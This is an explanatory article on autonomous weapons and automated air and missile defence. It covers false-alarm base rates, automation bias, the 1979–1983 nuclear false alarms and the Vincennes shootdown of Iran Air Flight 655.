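# Autonomous weapons and automated defence systems: flawed inputs, the value of human life, and the search for limits

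## How a weapon system turns sensor data into a decision to fire

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Such weapons predate the current debate about them. UNODA's *What are LAWS?*, a primer from the United Nations disarmament office on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), lists landmines, missile-defence systems, sentry systems and loitering munitions as examples of weapons with autonomous functions. Loitering munitions are drones with a built-in warhead that circle an area until an operator or an onboard sensor finds a target. All these weapons can work without artificial intelligence by following a fixed rule, such as firing at anything that approaches above a certain speed, but designers increasingly add software that has learned from examples what a target looks like.

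Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. The person who activates one may therefore not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out.

A decision-support system is software that proposes, ranks or describes targets, while a person formally decides whether to fire. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems back to the 1970s, when they ran on decision trees that specialists wrote by hand. Newer ones learn patterns from images, intercepted calls, radar data and social media posts.

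Military writers say a human is "in the loop" if a person must approve each attack, and "on the loop" if a person watches and can stop an attack that the machine has begun. These terms are informal. Before the United States revised its policy on autonomous weapons in 2023, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the policy did not contain the phrase "human in the loop". The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) instead refers to semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected, and operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which an operator can override. A supervised weapon still counts as autonomous because it can start an attack unprompted.

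Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on what counts as selecting a target. Under the American definition, an operator who picks out a particular formation of enemy tanks has selected a target. An operator who tells the weapon to attack any tank of a given model has only named a category, and a weapon that then finds tanks in that category by itself is autonomous.

States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. The American definition, which dates from 2012, has been widely used in the international debate, according to *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. France has reserved the term for weapons that can change their own rules of operation, a far narrower class. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records an objection to the word "lethal", on the grounds that lethality is an effect of a weapon rather than a characteristic of it.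 In September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which discusses these weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted a description by consensus. However, its chair called the text a "working characterization", according to a United Nations transcript, and Turkey stated for the record that it reads the text as descriptive only.

### From radar echo to launch

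Take an air-defence battery such as the American Patriot, and one unknown object that flies into range.

The radar sends out pulses and picks up their echoes. Hills, rain and birds return echoes too, and every receiver adds some noise, so the software compares each signal with a threshold and discards the weaker ones. Engineers or the crew set this threshold in advance, and nobody examines the echoes one at a time. Raising the threshold removes more clutter but also causes the radar to miss more small or distant objects.

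A single radar echo gives little more than a position. The software joins echoes from successive sweeps into a track, which is the defence system's record of one detected object, with its position, speed, height and presumed identity. The speed and course are correct only if the joined echoes all came from the same object. When two aircraft cross, the software can add an echo from one to the other's track. An operator who notices the error can correct or delete the track by hand.

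The software then classifies the track by comparing it with stored descriptions. A steep, very fast descent resembles a ballistic missile, and level flight at moderate speed resembles an aircraft. The software may also use identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio exchange in which an aircraft's transponder answers a coded signal to show that the aircraft is friendly. A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be off, broken or set to the wrong code, and an airliner carries no military codes. A person can overrule the classification if they have other evidence, such as a flight schedule, a radio call or a report from another unit.

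Next, a person or the system itself decides whether to fire. In the Patriot's manual mode, the machine detects and tracks targets, and a person decides whether and when to launch. In automatic mode, the system can launch by itself, but the operator can override it. The argument for automatic mode is that an incoming missile may not leave time for a person to decide. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the US Army's manual permits only manual mode against aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles. Crews typically use automatic mode against ballistic missiles and against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The label assigned in the previous step therefore also determines how much human checking a track gets, and an aircraft that the software mistakes for a ballistic or anti-radiation missile falls into the category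 that gets the least.

After launch, the interceptor flies towards a meeting point that the computer has calculated, takes corrections by radio, and tracks the target with its own radar as it closes in. Other munitions, called "fire and forget", find the target themselves after release, and the crew relies on tactics and timing to ensure that nothing else is in the area the seeker searches. The US Department of Defense classes these as semi-autonomous. It also classes weapons as semi-autonomous if they acquire, track, identify and prioritise targets, time the shot and guide it in, provided that an operator still chooses the targets. A person can therefore make the formal decision while relying almost entirely on what a machine produces.

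### Six kinds of flawed input

Each step works on the output of the step before it, and nothing in the later steps restores what an earlier one got wrong. Kostopoulos (2019), in *The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, divides the handling of military data into creation, collection, organisation and use. Errors can enter at any of these points, and they fall into six kinds:

- Sensor artefact: a reflection, interference or a failing part produces a signal where there is no object.
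- Test data taken for real: a simulated attack from an exercise or a trial reaches a live display.
- Misaligned or mislabelled data: the sensor has picked up a real object, but the system puts it in the wrong place or the wrong category.
- Stale record: an entry was true when someone made it, and the place or person has changed since.
- Deliberate deception: an opponent uses decoys, false signals or tampered data.
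- Conditions unlike those the system was built for: the measurements are accurate, but the designers did not prepare for this traffic, weather or behaviour.

An opponent can also deceive software that learns from examples by corrupting its training. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2022) describes "poisoning", in which an attacker adds false examples with wrong labels to the training data. This damages the software before the weapon is deployed, and even a sensor that works well will not reveal the damage.

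Unfamiliar conditions are the hardest of the six to test for, because testers can only try conditions they have thought of. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote a 2021 report for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, argues that autonomous systems will inevitably fail in ways no one can foresee, because battlefields vary more than any data set developers can collect. To show how small such a data set can be, Wood and colleagues cite the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose maker advertises an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 images. Played as video, that many frames would last between 3.7 and 9.25 hours, depending on the frame rate. The comparison is a little unfair, as Wood and colleagues partly concede, because developers probably choose still images carefully, and an algorithm can learn more from varied stills than from hours of similar footage. But the advertised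 total doesn't show how varied the images are.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even without a flaw of this kind, most of a very accurate detector's alarms can be false if the base rate, the share of observed objects that are threats, is low.

Some invented numbers show the effect. A system watches 10,000 tracks, of which 10 are threats. It raises an alarm for 99% of the threats and for 1% of the harmless tracks. That gives about 10 true alarms, and about 100 false alarms from the 9,990 harmless tracks. (A false alarm is a harmless object or event reported as a threat.) An alarm is right about 9% of the time, although the system sorts 99% of all tracks correctly. In general:

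P(threat given alarm) = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

p is the base rate, s the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The numerator is the share of all tracks that are threats and set off an alarm. The denominator adds the share that are harmless but set one off.

In this example, reducing false alarms helps far more than improving detection. Raising the detection rate, s, to 100% leaves the chance that an alarm is a real threat at about 9%, while cutting the false alarm rate tenfold, to 0.1%, raises that chance to about half. If 5,000 of the 10,000 tracks were threats, 99% of the original system's alarms would be correct. A system that did well in an exercise with many simulated missiles can therefore do badly when nearly all the tracks are friendly aircraft. Real base rates can also be lower than the invented one, as in Iraq in 2003, where Brookings counts nine ballistic missile attacks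 in the first 30 days against 41,000 aircraft sorties.

An alarm that is right 9% of the time is still useful, because it picks out nearly all the threats and cuts 10,000 tracks to 110, which a crew could examine more closely if it had time. Firing on every alarm would mean about ten wrong shots for each right one, but holding fire could let through a missile that kills the crew and the people they are protecting. The US Department of Defense openly accepts this trade-off. It aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, and says that this does not mean never firing. The acceptable level depends on who is harmed by each kind of mistake, which the formula does not take into account.

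### Second sensors, second readings and automation bias

Suppose a second sensor, as accurate as the first, examines the tracks that raised an alarm. If its errors are independent of the first sensor's, it confirms 99% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones. That leaves about 10 true alarms and about one false alarm, so an alarm that both sensors raise is right about 91% of the time. However, the system is slightly more likely to miss a real threat, because both sensors now have to detect it.

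A second source helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first's. If a second analyst or program goes over the same radar data, a false echo in those data will still be there, so all 100 false alarms survive the check and the figure stays at 9%. If the second source repeats the first one's mistake half the time, the figure rises only to about 16%. Two displays that draw on one database count as one source, even if they are far apart. A second reading of the same data can still catch a person's misreading of a correct display.

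Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, undermines human review. An operator who approves whatever the screen recommends adds no information, so the alarm is no more reliable after approval than before. In a 2017 report quoted by Brookings, John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the US Army's studies of the Patriot missile system, found that people are very poor at watching a machine and stepping in when it fails. He explained that designers automate a task because the machine presumably does it better than a person, then assign a person to supervise it.

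Wood and colleagues add that the way software presents a recommendation can make people more likely to accept it without question, and that software which nominates targets lets them hand it a decision about who may live or die. Their article is a taxonomy of military systems, so it supports the concern without measuring how large the effect is. An operator should usually defer to a machine that is more accurate than he is, but he goes wrong if the machine becomes less reliable, for instance because the base rate has changed, and he trusts it as much as before. Governments have recognised this problem. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a negotiating draft since replaced by a later version, called on states to prevent and mitigate automation bias as much as possible.

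### Three legal duties and two complaints

International humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, places three duties on an attacker. The attacker must attack only military targets (distinction), avoid causing civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military gain (proportionality), and take feasible steps to verify targets and spare civilians (precautions). The GGE on LAWS draft states that these obligations bind states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not machines, so whoever uses the weapon must meet them.

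Distinction, proportionality and precautions all depend on data. A mislabelled track can lead an attacker to treat civilians as a military target, and a wrong count of the people in a building can make a disproportionate attack seem proportionate. The duty to take precautions includes looking for an independent second source when there is time. Proportionality also requires the attacker to weigh expected civilian deaths against expected military gain. The two have no common unit, so sensor data alone can't settle the comparison.

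Critics of autonomous weapons make two complaints that are easy to confuse. One is that the machine gets the facts wrong and kills the wrong people. The other is that a machine cannot value a human life, even when it has every fact right. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) lists the affront to human dignity when a machine makes a life-or-death decision separately from concerns about distinction, proportionality and accountability.

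Some objections to autonomous weapons concern the accuracy of their information, while others concern whether a machine should make the choice to kill at all. Better sensors, more current records and fewer false alarms address only the first kind. Even a weapon that never mistook an airliner for a bomber and knew exactly who was in a house would still leave the choice to a machine. Putting a person in charge may answer the second kind of objection, provided that the person weighs the value of the lives at stake and does not simply approve what is on the screen. But an officer who takes every death seriously can still destroy the wrong building because his map is ten years old.

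## False warnings of nuclear attack in 1979, 1980 and 1983

No country has ever fired a nuclear missile at another, so every warning of such an attack has been false, but no government can safely ignore one. In the United States, officers were handling such alarms routinely by 1980. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), records 78 conferences in 1979, and 69 in the first half of 1980, at which duty officers discussed a detection that might threaten North America. The officers held another 3,703 routine conferences on other events in the same 18 months.

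These conferences ended when the commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that assesses warning data from beneath Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, judged whether there was a threat. If he thought there might be one, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The last step was a missile attack conference with the president, which nobody had ever convened. The senators list four threat assessment conferences in those 18 months. One began when a falling rocket body looked like a missile launch on radar, and another when the Soviet Union fired four missiles in training, one of which seemed to be heading for the United States. The other two began with false data in NORAD's own computers.

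### How satellites and radars check each other

American warning satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust shortly after launch, and ground radars detect the missile itself some minutes later. Something in the atmosphere or on the ground can look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it will not also produce a radar echo that follows a missile's path. The two kinds of sensor therefore tend to produce different errors. A missile from the Soviet Union took about 30 minutes to arrive, which left time for both to detect it, but one launched from a submarine near the coast took less.

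When a working sensor detects no missiles, that is also evidence. Forden, Podvig and Postol write in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) that the satellites' most important function had been to assure leaders that nobody had launched missiles. The order of detection matters too. In *Daily Report Item*, a note to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Odom (1978) described an alarm from a radar near the end of the warning sequence. The radar's place in the sequence meant that an attack was very unlikely from the beginning, presumably because earlier sensors would have detected the missiles first. NORAD found a computer mistake within seven minutes.

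This check works only if the second sensor's data reach decision-makers by a separate route. In 1980 the satellites and the newest coastal radars sent their data straight to all four main command posts, including those of the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers. Data from the other radars went to NORAD, which analysed them and passed on the results.

### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

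NORAD tested new software on the computers that ran the live warning system. On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack from one of these tests passed into the live system, which automatically sent it to other command posts. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, calls this a distortion, because the simulation reached the live display in a way NORAD never explained. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not replicate the precise failure.

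The attack's designers had meant it to look real, and the staff at Cheyenne Mountain did not immediately recognise it as false. The screens showed more than 200 missiles approaching from submarines alone. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described what happened next in a memorandum to Carter that accompanies Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*. Within a minute, officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches. A threat assessment conference judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes for NORAD's own assessment.

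By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not on board. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, and he found the episode reassuring on the whole because people had overridden the computer's mistake. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Marshal Shulman, an adviser at the State Department, thought the American reply to Brezhnev was insulting. He also complained of complacency about false alerts, which he said were not rare.

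NORAD installed a separate test site for $16 million to keep tests away from the live system, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by GAO, Congress's auditors. The auditors traced the failures of 1979 and 1980 to faulty procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages.

### June 1980: twos in place of zeros

NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts to confirm the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a chip in the equipment that prepared the messages began randomly changing some of the zeros to twos. The National Security Archive puts the price of the chip at 46 cents. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route, so it never showed the error, and NORAD had no display of the messages it was sending.

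The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter, describes the events. On 28 May 1980 the Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to act. On 3 June, at about 2:26 in the morning in Washington, the same screen showed two missiles from submarines and then 200. The command's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. But in less than two minutes the command had ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. It took this precaution even when it knew the data were ambiguous, because bombers on the ground would have had only minutes to escape.

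After six minutes the screen showed 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by the northern radars. After 12 minutes the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and soon afterwards it showed 220 intercontinental missiles as having already landed.

Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had rejected the data within minutes, for three reasons. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sequence that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. That they saw different attacks was partly luck. If the chip had sent the same plausible number to every command post, the officers would have had to rely on the sensors alone.

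The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference largely to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also required the Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for take-off, and the aircraft left the ground after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no attack.

NORAD then added a program to catch the error if it returned, and ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. On 6 June the fault returned, the program did not stop it, and bomber crews started their engines again. GAO records a threat assessment conference that day too, but Brown's memorandum mentions only the lowest level of conference. Engineers concluded that the chip had caused the fault, although Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests.

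The best-known story about these alarms may be about the one on 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates the calls to November 1979. The hour and the jump in numbers fit the June alarm better, and a later Archive collection quotes Odom saying that he monitored that night's conference call and found it "eerie".

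Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war, because many more human decisions stood between starting a bomber's engines and dropping a bomb. In 1985 GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgments can be true, because even a bomber that took off by mistake and never attacked might have led Soviet officers to think an attack had begun. The political scientist Scott Sagan, cited by the National Security Archive, argues that the same faults could have ended worse during a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had happened to be testing missiles at the time.

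Brown worried that repeated false alarms would also lead officers to ignore a real one, and the senators asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack if stray data had arrived at the same time. NORAD changed the filler message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, added software to compare each outgoing message with its source, and installed a display of its outgoing messages. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. The old rule had not required this check because it takes a little time.

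### September 1983: Petrov and the Oko satellites

The Soviet Union also planned to combine satellites and radars. Podvig (1994) explains that a warning was supposed to come from at least two sets of detectors that worked on different physical principles. But the Soviet Union never finished its radar network, so it could not follow this rule strictly and relied more on its satellites. The satellite system, called Oko ("eye"), went into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018).

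On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Oko's command centre near Moscow. Three weeks earlier the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner, and relations with the United States were very bad. The computer showed one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov's job was to evaluate the satellite data and report to his superiors, and he reported the warning as a false alarm.

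According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, Petrov judged the warning false mainly because an American first strike would have used a barrage of missiles to cripple the Soviet Union, and five could not do that. He also distrusted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radars showed nothing. RallyPoint's *Stanislav Petrov* adds that the alarm had passed through 30 layers of verification suspiciously fast.

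Some of Petrov's reasons were stronger than others. The lack of radar detections was weak evidence of a false alarm in the first minutes, because missiles from North America would not yet have come into the radars' view, but it became stronger as time passed. His distrust of the satellites was better founded than most officers' would have been, since he spent much of his working time refining Oko's software. His argument from the small number of missiles was good, but it depended on the particular error. If Oko had shown 200 missiles, as the American screens did in 1980, the same reasoning would have been grounds for believing the warning.

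The usual explanation of the error is a rare alignment of sunlight, high cloud over North Dakota and the satellites' orbits, which made reflected light resemble the heat of rocket engines. RallyPoint says engineers later corrected the problem by checking the data against a satellite in geostationary orbit, which sees the same place from a different angle. This check is weaker than radar because both satellites rely on light, but it deals with this fault.

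### Whether Petrov prevented a war

There are two reasons to doubt the popular account that Petrov's report alone prevented a Soviet launch. He could not launch anything himself, and his superiors may not have depended on him for news of the alarm. Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013) says that five apparent launches had triggered an automatic alert to the general staff. The site is not a strong source on Soviet procedure, but if it is right, Petrov supplied an assessment of an alarm that senior officers already knew about.

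The other doubt is about Soviet plans. Pavel Podvig, a historian of Soviet nuclear forces, argues in *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983* (2022) that the story assumes the Soviet Union was ready to launch as soon as its warning system detected an attack. He says it had instead built its forces to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. His *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002) adds that the system's main requirement was to detect a large-scale attack, and that it did not have to detect isolated launches. An alarm about five missiles was therefore unlikely to trigger an all-out response.

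Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, disagreed. He believed that Soviet leaders would have decided to retaliate if they were told an attack was under way and had only a couple of minutes to respond. Podvig has better evidence about how the forces were organised, but Blair's point is about how frightened people behave, and leaders may not follow a plan to wait. Petrov probably did not save the world single-handedly, and as far as Podvig knows he never claimed to, but he did make a dangerous misjudgment higher in the chain of command less likely.

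### Perimeter

During the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system for retaliating after an attack even if the leaders who would order it had been killed. The National Security Archive describes it as semi-automatic. If certain conditions were met, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch command rockets, which would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

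In the archive's account, people launch Perimeter's command rockets. This distinguishes it from the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, to which it is often compared, which fires by itself and cannot be stopped. Blair was still uneasy that so few people had the power to launch, with so much automation around them. They would be cut off from their commanders, and it is hard to see what independent information they could use to reject the system's warnings.

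It is not established exactly which conditions Perimeter required, how it tested for them, or how much freedom the officers had to refuse. The archive says that Perimeter may have been operational as late as the early 1990s, and that only Russian declassification could clarify how it developed. One argument in its favour is that leaders who trust that retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to launch on an unconfirmed warning, and that nuclear explosions are harder to misidentify than a glint of sunlight. But an error in Perimeter would come when the people best placed to correct it were dead or out of reach.

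### Automation and human control in 2026

In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the annual defence authorisation act the following month, Congress made it American policy that artificial intelligence should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

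These commitments rule out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself. They would have changed nothing in 1979, 1980 or 1983, when people controlled the decision throughout and the danger came from false information on their screens. Under both texts, a president who has only a few minutes to decide, and a wrong assessment to which software has assigned high confidence, is still in control.

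One argument for automating more of the assessment is the shortage of time. Podvig's 2002 history explains that a country planning to launch before enemy missiles land must make its procedures for assessing data and deciding almost automatic. There are also more data than people can combine by hand. Hart and Goldwater accepted in 1980 that the United States could not run its warning system without computers, though they stressed that trained people judged the data at every step. Software could compare data from satellites, radars and communication lines in seconds and flag disagreements. A simple automated check of outgoing messages against the data they were supposed to contain could have caught the fault of June 1980 before any crew left its barracks.

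But speed also removes the time in which people caught these errors. Podvig concludes that if the procedures are nearly automatic, there may be no time to recognise a false alarm, so the system has to be more reliable than any yet built. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), he adds that people normally do not know how an artificial intelligence system reaches its conclusions, so they cannot be certain that its assessment is correct. An officer in 1980 could ask which sensor had detected the missiles and learn that none had. Software that merges every source into one probability of attack could hide that information, unless its designers keep the separate readings visible.

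There is also little data to train the software on. Developers have recordings of real missile tests but none of a mass nuclear attack, so the software would have to learn from simulations. It might then mistake a simulated attack, like the one NORAD's screens showed in November 1979, for a real one.

The other reply is that governments can give themselves more time instead of deciding faster. The National Security Archive notes that the risk of a false warning is one argument for taking American land-based missiles off high alert. A country that does not need to launch within minutes can wait for a second sensor to confirm the attack, or for the first explosion. An enemy might destroy the missiles during that wait, but this is less worrying for a country with submarines that would survive.

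Independent sensors remain the best protection for either approach, and Russia now has fewer of them. Podvig's *Blog archive* on early warning lists four working satellites of the current Russian system in January 2024 and apparently three in March 2025. In December 2025 he wrote that the satellite part of the system was "not in good shape". He had argued in 2002 that an earlier decline was unlikely to raise the risk of error much, because Soviet and Russian planners had never relied on complete coverage. That argument is reassuring today only if Russian procedures still allow for the gaps.

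The pressure to automate is probably greatest in missile defence. In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for the shield now called Golden Dome, including interceptors in orbit that can hit a missile while its engines are still burning. That phase lasts only a few minutes, so the defender would have to detect the launch, identify it and fire before a ground radar on the other side of the world could confirm what the satellites had detected. A mistaken interception is much less harmful than a mistaken nuclear strike, so it is easier to justify giving the machine more autonomy. But the target could be a rocket carrying a satellite or a crew, and the country that launched it would have to work out, quickly and from its own sensors, why someone had shot it down.

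## Two airliners shot down, in 1988 and 2020

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. On 8 January 2020 an Iranian missile unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing 176 people. People decided to fire in both cases. In 1988 the ship's instruments tracked the airliner correctly, but the crew misreported what they showed. If Iran's account of the 2020 shootdown is true, the operator relied on incorrect information on a screen.

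The Vincennes carried Aegis, a US Navy system that combines a powerful radar with computers that track many objects at once and guide missiles to them. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry. His report, Fogarty (1988), *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, draws on Aegis tapes that recorded, second by second, what the system detected and which buttons many of the operators pressed. Fogarty could therefore compare the system's data with what the crew believed.

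### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off. The boats had fired at its helicopter, and the cruiser opened fire on them at 9:43, ship's time. Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, writes in *The Fog of War* that the cruiser had crossed into Iranian waters against standing orders, which the Navy left out of the public version of Fogarty's report.

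Flight 655, an Airbus A300, took off at 9:47 from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport, for a half-hour flight to Dubai. Aegis detected it at once, 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". A sailor checked the civilian flight timetable but did not find the flight. It was 27 minutes late, the timetable used a different time zone, and the control room was dark.

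The crew then misidentified the airliner. Aircraft answer friend-or-foe (IFF) signals in several modes. Mode II is for military aircraft only, while airliners and military aircraft both use Mode III. The Airbus sent only a Mode III code throughout its flight, but at about 9:50 the sailor in charge of identification reported a Mode II code that American intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. He had selected the airliner as it left the airport, but the area from which his equipment received replies did not move with it, so for almost 90 seconds he was monitoring the airfield. The Mode II reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, whose signal travelled unusually far in that morning's atmospheric conditions. Another operator then labelled the airliner's track "F-14" on one of the ship's large screens.

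The crew sent ten radio warnings by Cox's count, seven on a military distress frequency and three on the civilian one, but none on the air traffic control frequencies, where the pilot was busy talking. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency. The crew took his silence as a sign of hostile intent, although he would also have been silent if he had not heard the warnings.

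At 9:51 Captain Will Rogers told his headquarters that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. An officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. When the aircraft reached 20 miles, Rogers held fire because his ship had detected none of the radar signals a fighter would normally send out. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the control room. At 9:54 Rogers turned the firing key. Two missiles hit the airliner eight miles from the ship, at 13,500 feet. He had made his decision three minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of the aircraft.

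Experience may also have misled the crew about how common airliners were. In the month before, American ships had challenged 150 aircraft in the Gulf, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. More than a thousand airliners crossed the Gulf every week, but ships seldom needed to challenge them because most were easy to recognise by their height and route. An airliner still climbing out of an Iranian airport was a routine flight, but unusual among the aircraft that ships challenged.

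### Reports of a descent

The tapes show that Flight 655 climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit. The ship's crew reported its altitude correctly until it was about 15 miles away. Then a petty officer who relayed track information over the internal circuit began reporting that it was descending. The first such report came 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire.

The petty officer's own console showed the height increasing. So did the console in front of the officer who advised Rogers on air defence, but he passed on the report without looking. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told the investigators.

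His superiors disagreed about how much this mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent may have been decisive. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have decided the outcome, because an unidentified aircraft that ignored warnings and kept approaching would have looked threatening at any height. Crist has the stronger argument. Fogarty himself called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent, and a steady climb was one of the few signs in the airliner's favour that the crew could measure. Crowe is right, though, that Rogers had other reasons to fire, including intelligence warnings of an attack that weekend and the memory of the USS Stark, which an Iraqi aircraft had hit by mistake the year before.

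Navy medical specialists attributed the error to "scenario fulfilment", meaning that the petty officer was convinced an F-14 was attacking and unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Fogarty also suggested a simpler possibility, that the petty officer may have been reading out the aircraft's distance in miles as it approached, and that his listeners may have taken falling numbers such as eleven, ten and nine for its height in thousands of feet.

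The crew remembered some events as happening earlier than they did. One supervisor recalled the airliner at 7,800 feet. According to the tapes, it was at that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell towards the sea. The ship's own report gave the same height, with the aircraft descending at 445 knots. Crowe at first gave the public a similar account, and Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* describes how Fogarty's findings contradicted it.

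### Track 4474 and track 4131

A third explanation involves the number that the computers gave to the airliner. Ships use track numbers so that everyone can refer to the same object. Cox and U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* between them give the following sequence:

1. The Vincennes detected the airliner and reported it to other ships as track 4474.
2. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was following the same aircraft as track 4131. The two ships' computers exchanged data, and the Vincennes dropped its own number and adopted 4131.
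3. The system gave the unused number, 4474, to an American navy jet over the Gulf of Oman, which was descending towards its aircraft carrier.
4. Rogers, who was occupied with the gunboats, asked what track 4474 was doing. The control room answered that it was descending at 450 knots.

The answer accurately described the navy jet, but the airliner was climbing at about 380 knots. Whoever answered had read the display correctly, but Rogers had unknowingly asked about the wrong aircraft.

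Fogarty's report does not contain Rogers's question, but its timeline shows that an operator on the Vincennes selected track 4474 for five seconds at about 9:52. It also shows that the number was assigned at that time to an aircraft 110 miles to the south-east, flying at 448 knots. This position fits the Gulf of Oman. The speed is close to the 445 knots the ship later reported for the airliner, although according to the tapes the airliner never flew nearly that fast.

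Fogarty concluded that no mix-up of tracks had occurred on the data link, but he ruled out only that two aircraft had shared the number 4131, not that an old number had passed to a new aircraft. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, compared the records with an interview with Rogers and found support for his argument about the track number. *The Vicennes incident*, a later article from the same naval college, treats the swapped numbers more cautiously, as one possible explanation.

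The swap can't fully explain the reports of a descent, because track 4474 disappeared from the system about 40 seconds after the operator selected it, and the crew kept reporting one until the ship fired its missiles. The wrong answer may have started or strengthened the crew's belief that the aircraft was descending, and a petty officer who was shouting by then may have kept it going.

### Whether Aegis worked

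Fogarty concluded that Aegis had "functioned as designed" and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on it alone. The tapes show the correct height, speed and IFF code throughout, which supports the first conclusion. Crowe said that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, which was left to human judgment. The radar operators could not even tell a large aircraft from a small one.

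But the design made some of the mistakes easy. The four large screens that Rogers and his senior officers watched could not show changes in an aircraft's altitude. To learn whether an aircraft was climbing, an officer had to find a number on a smaller display, remember it and look again. The IFF equipment stayed set to receive signals from the airport until someone changed its range by hand. And a track number that a captain had heard minutes earlier could be reassigned to another aircraft without his noticing.

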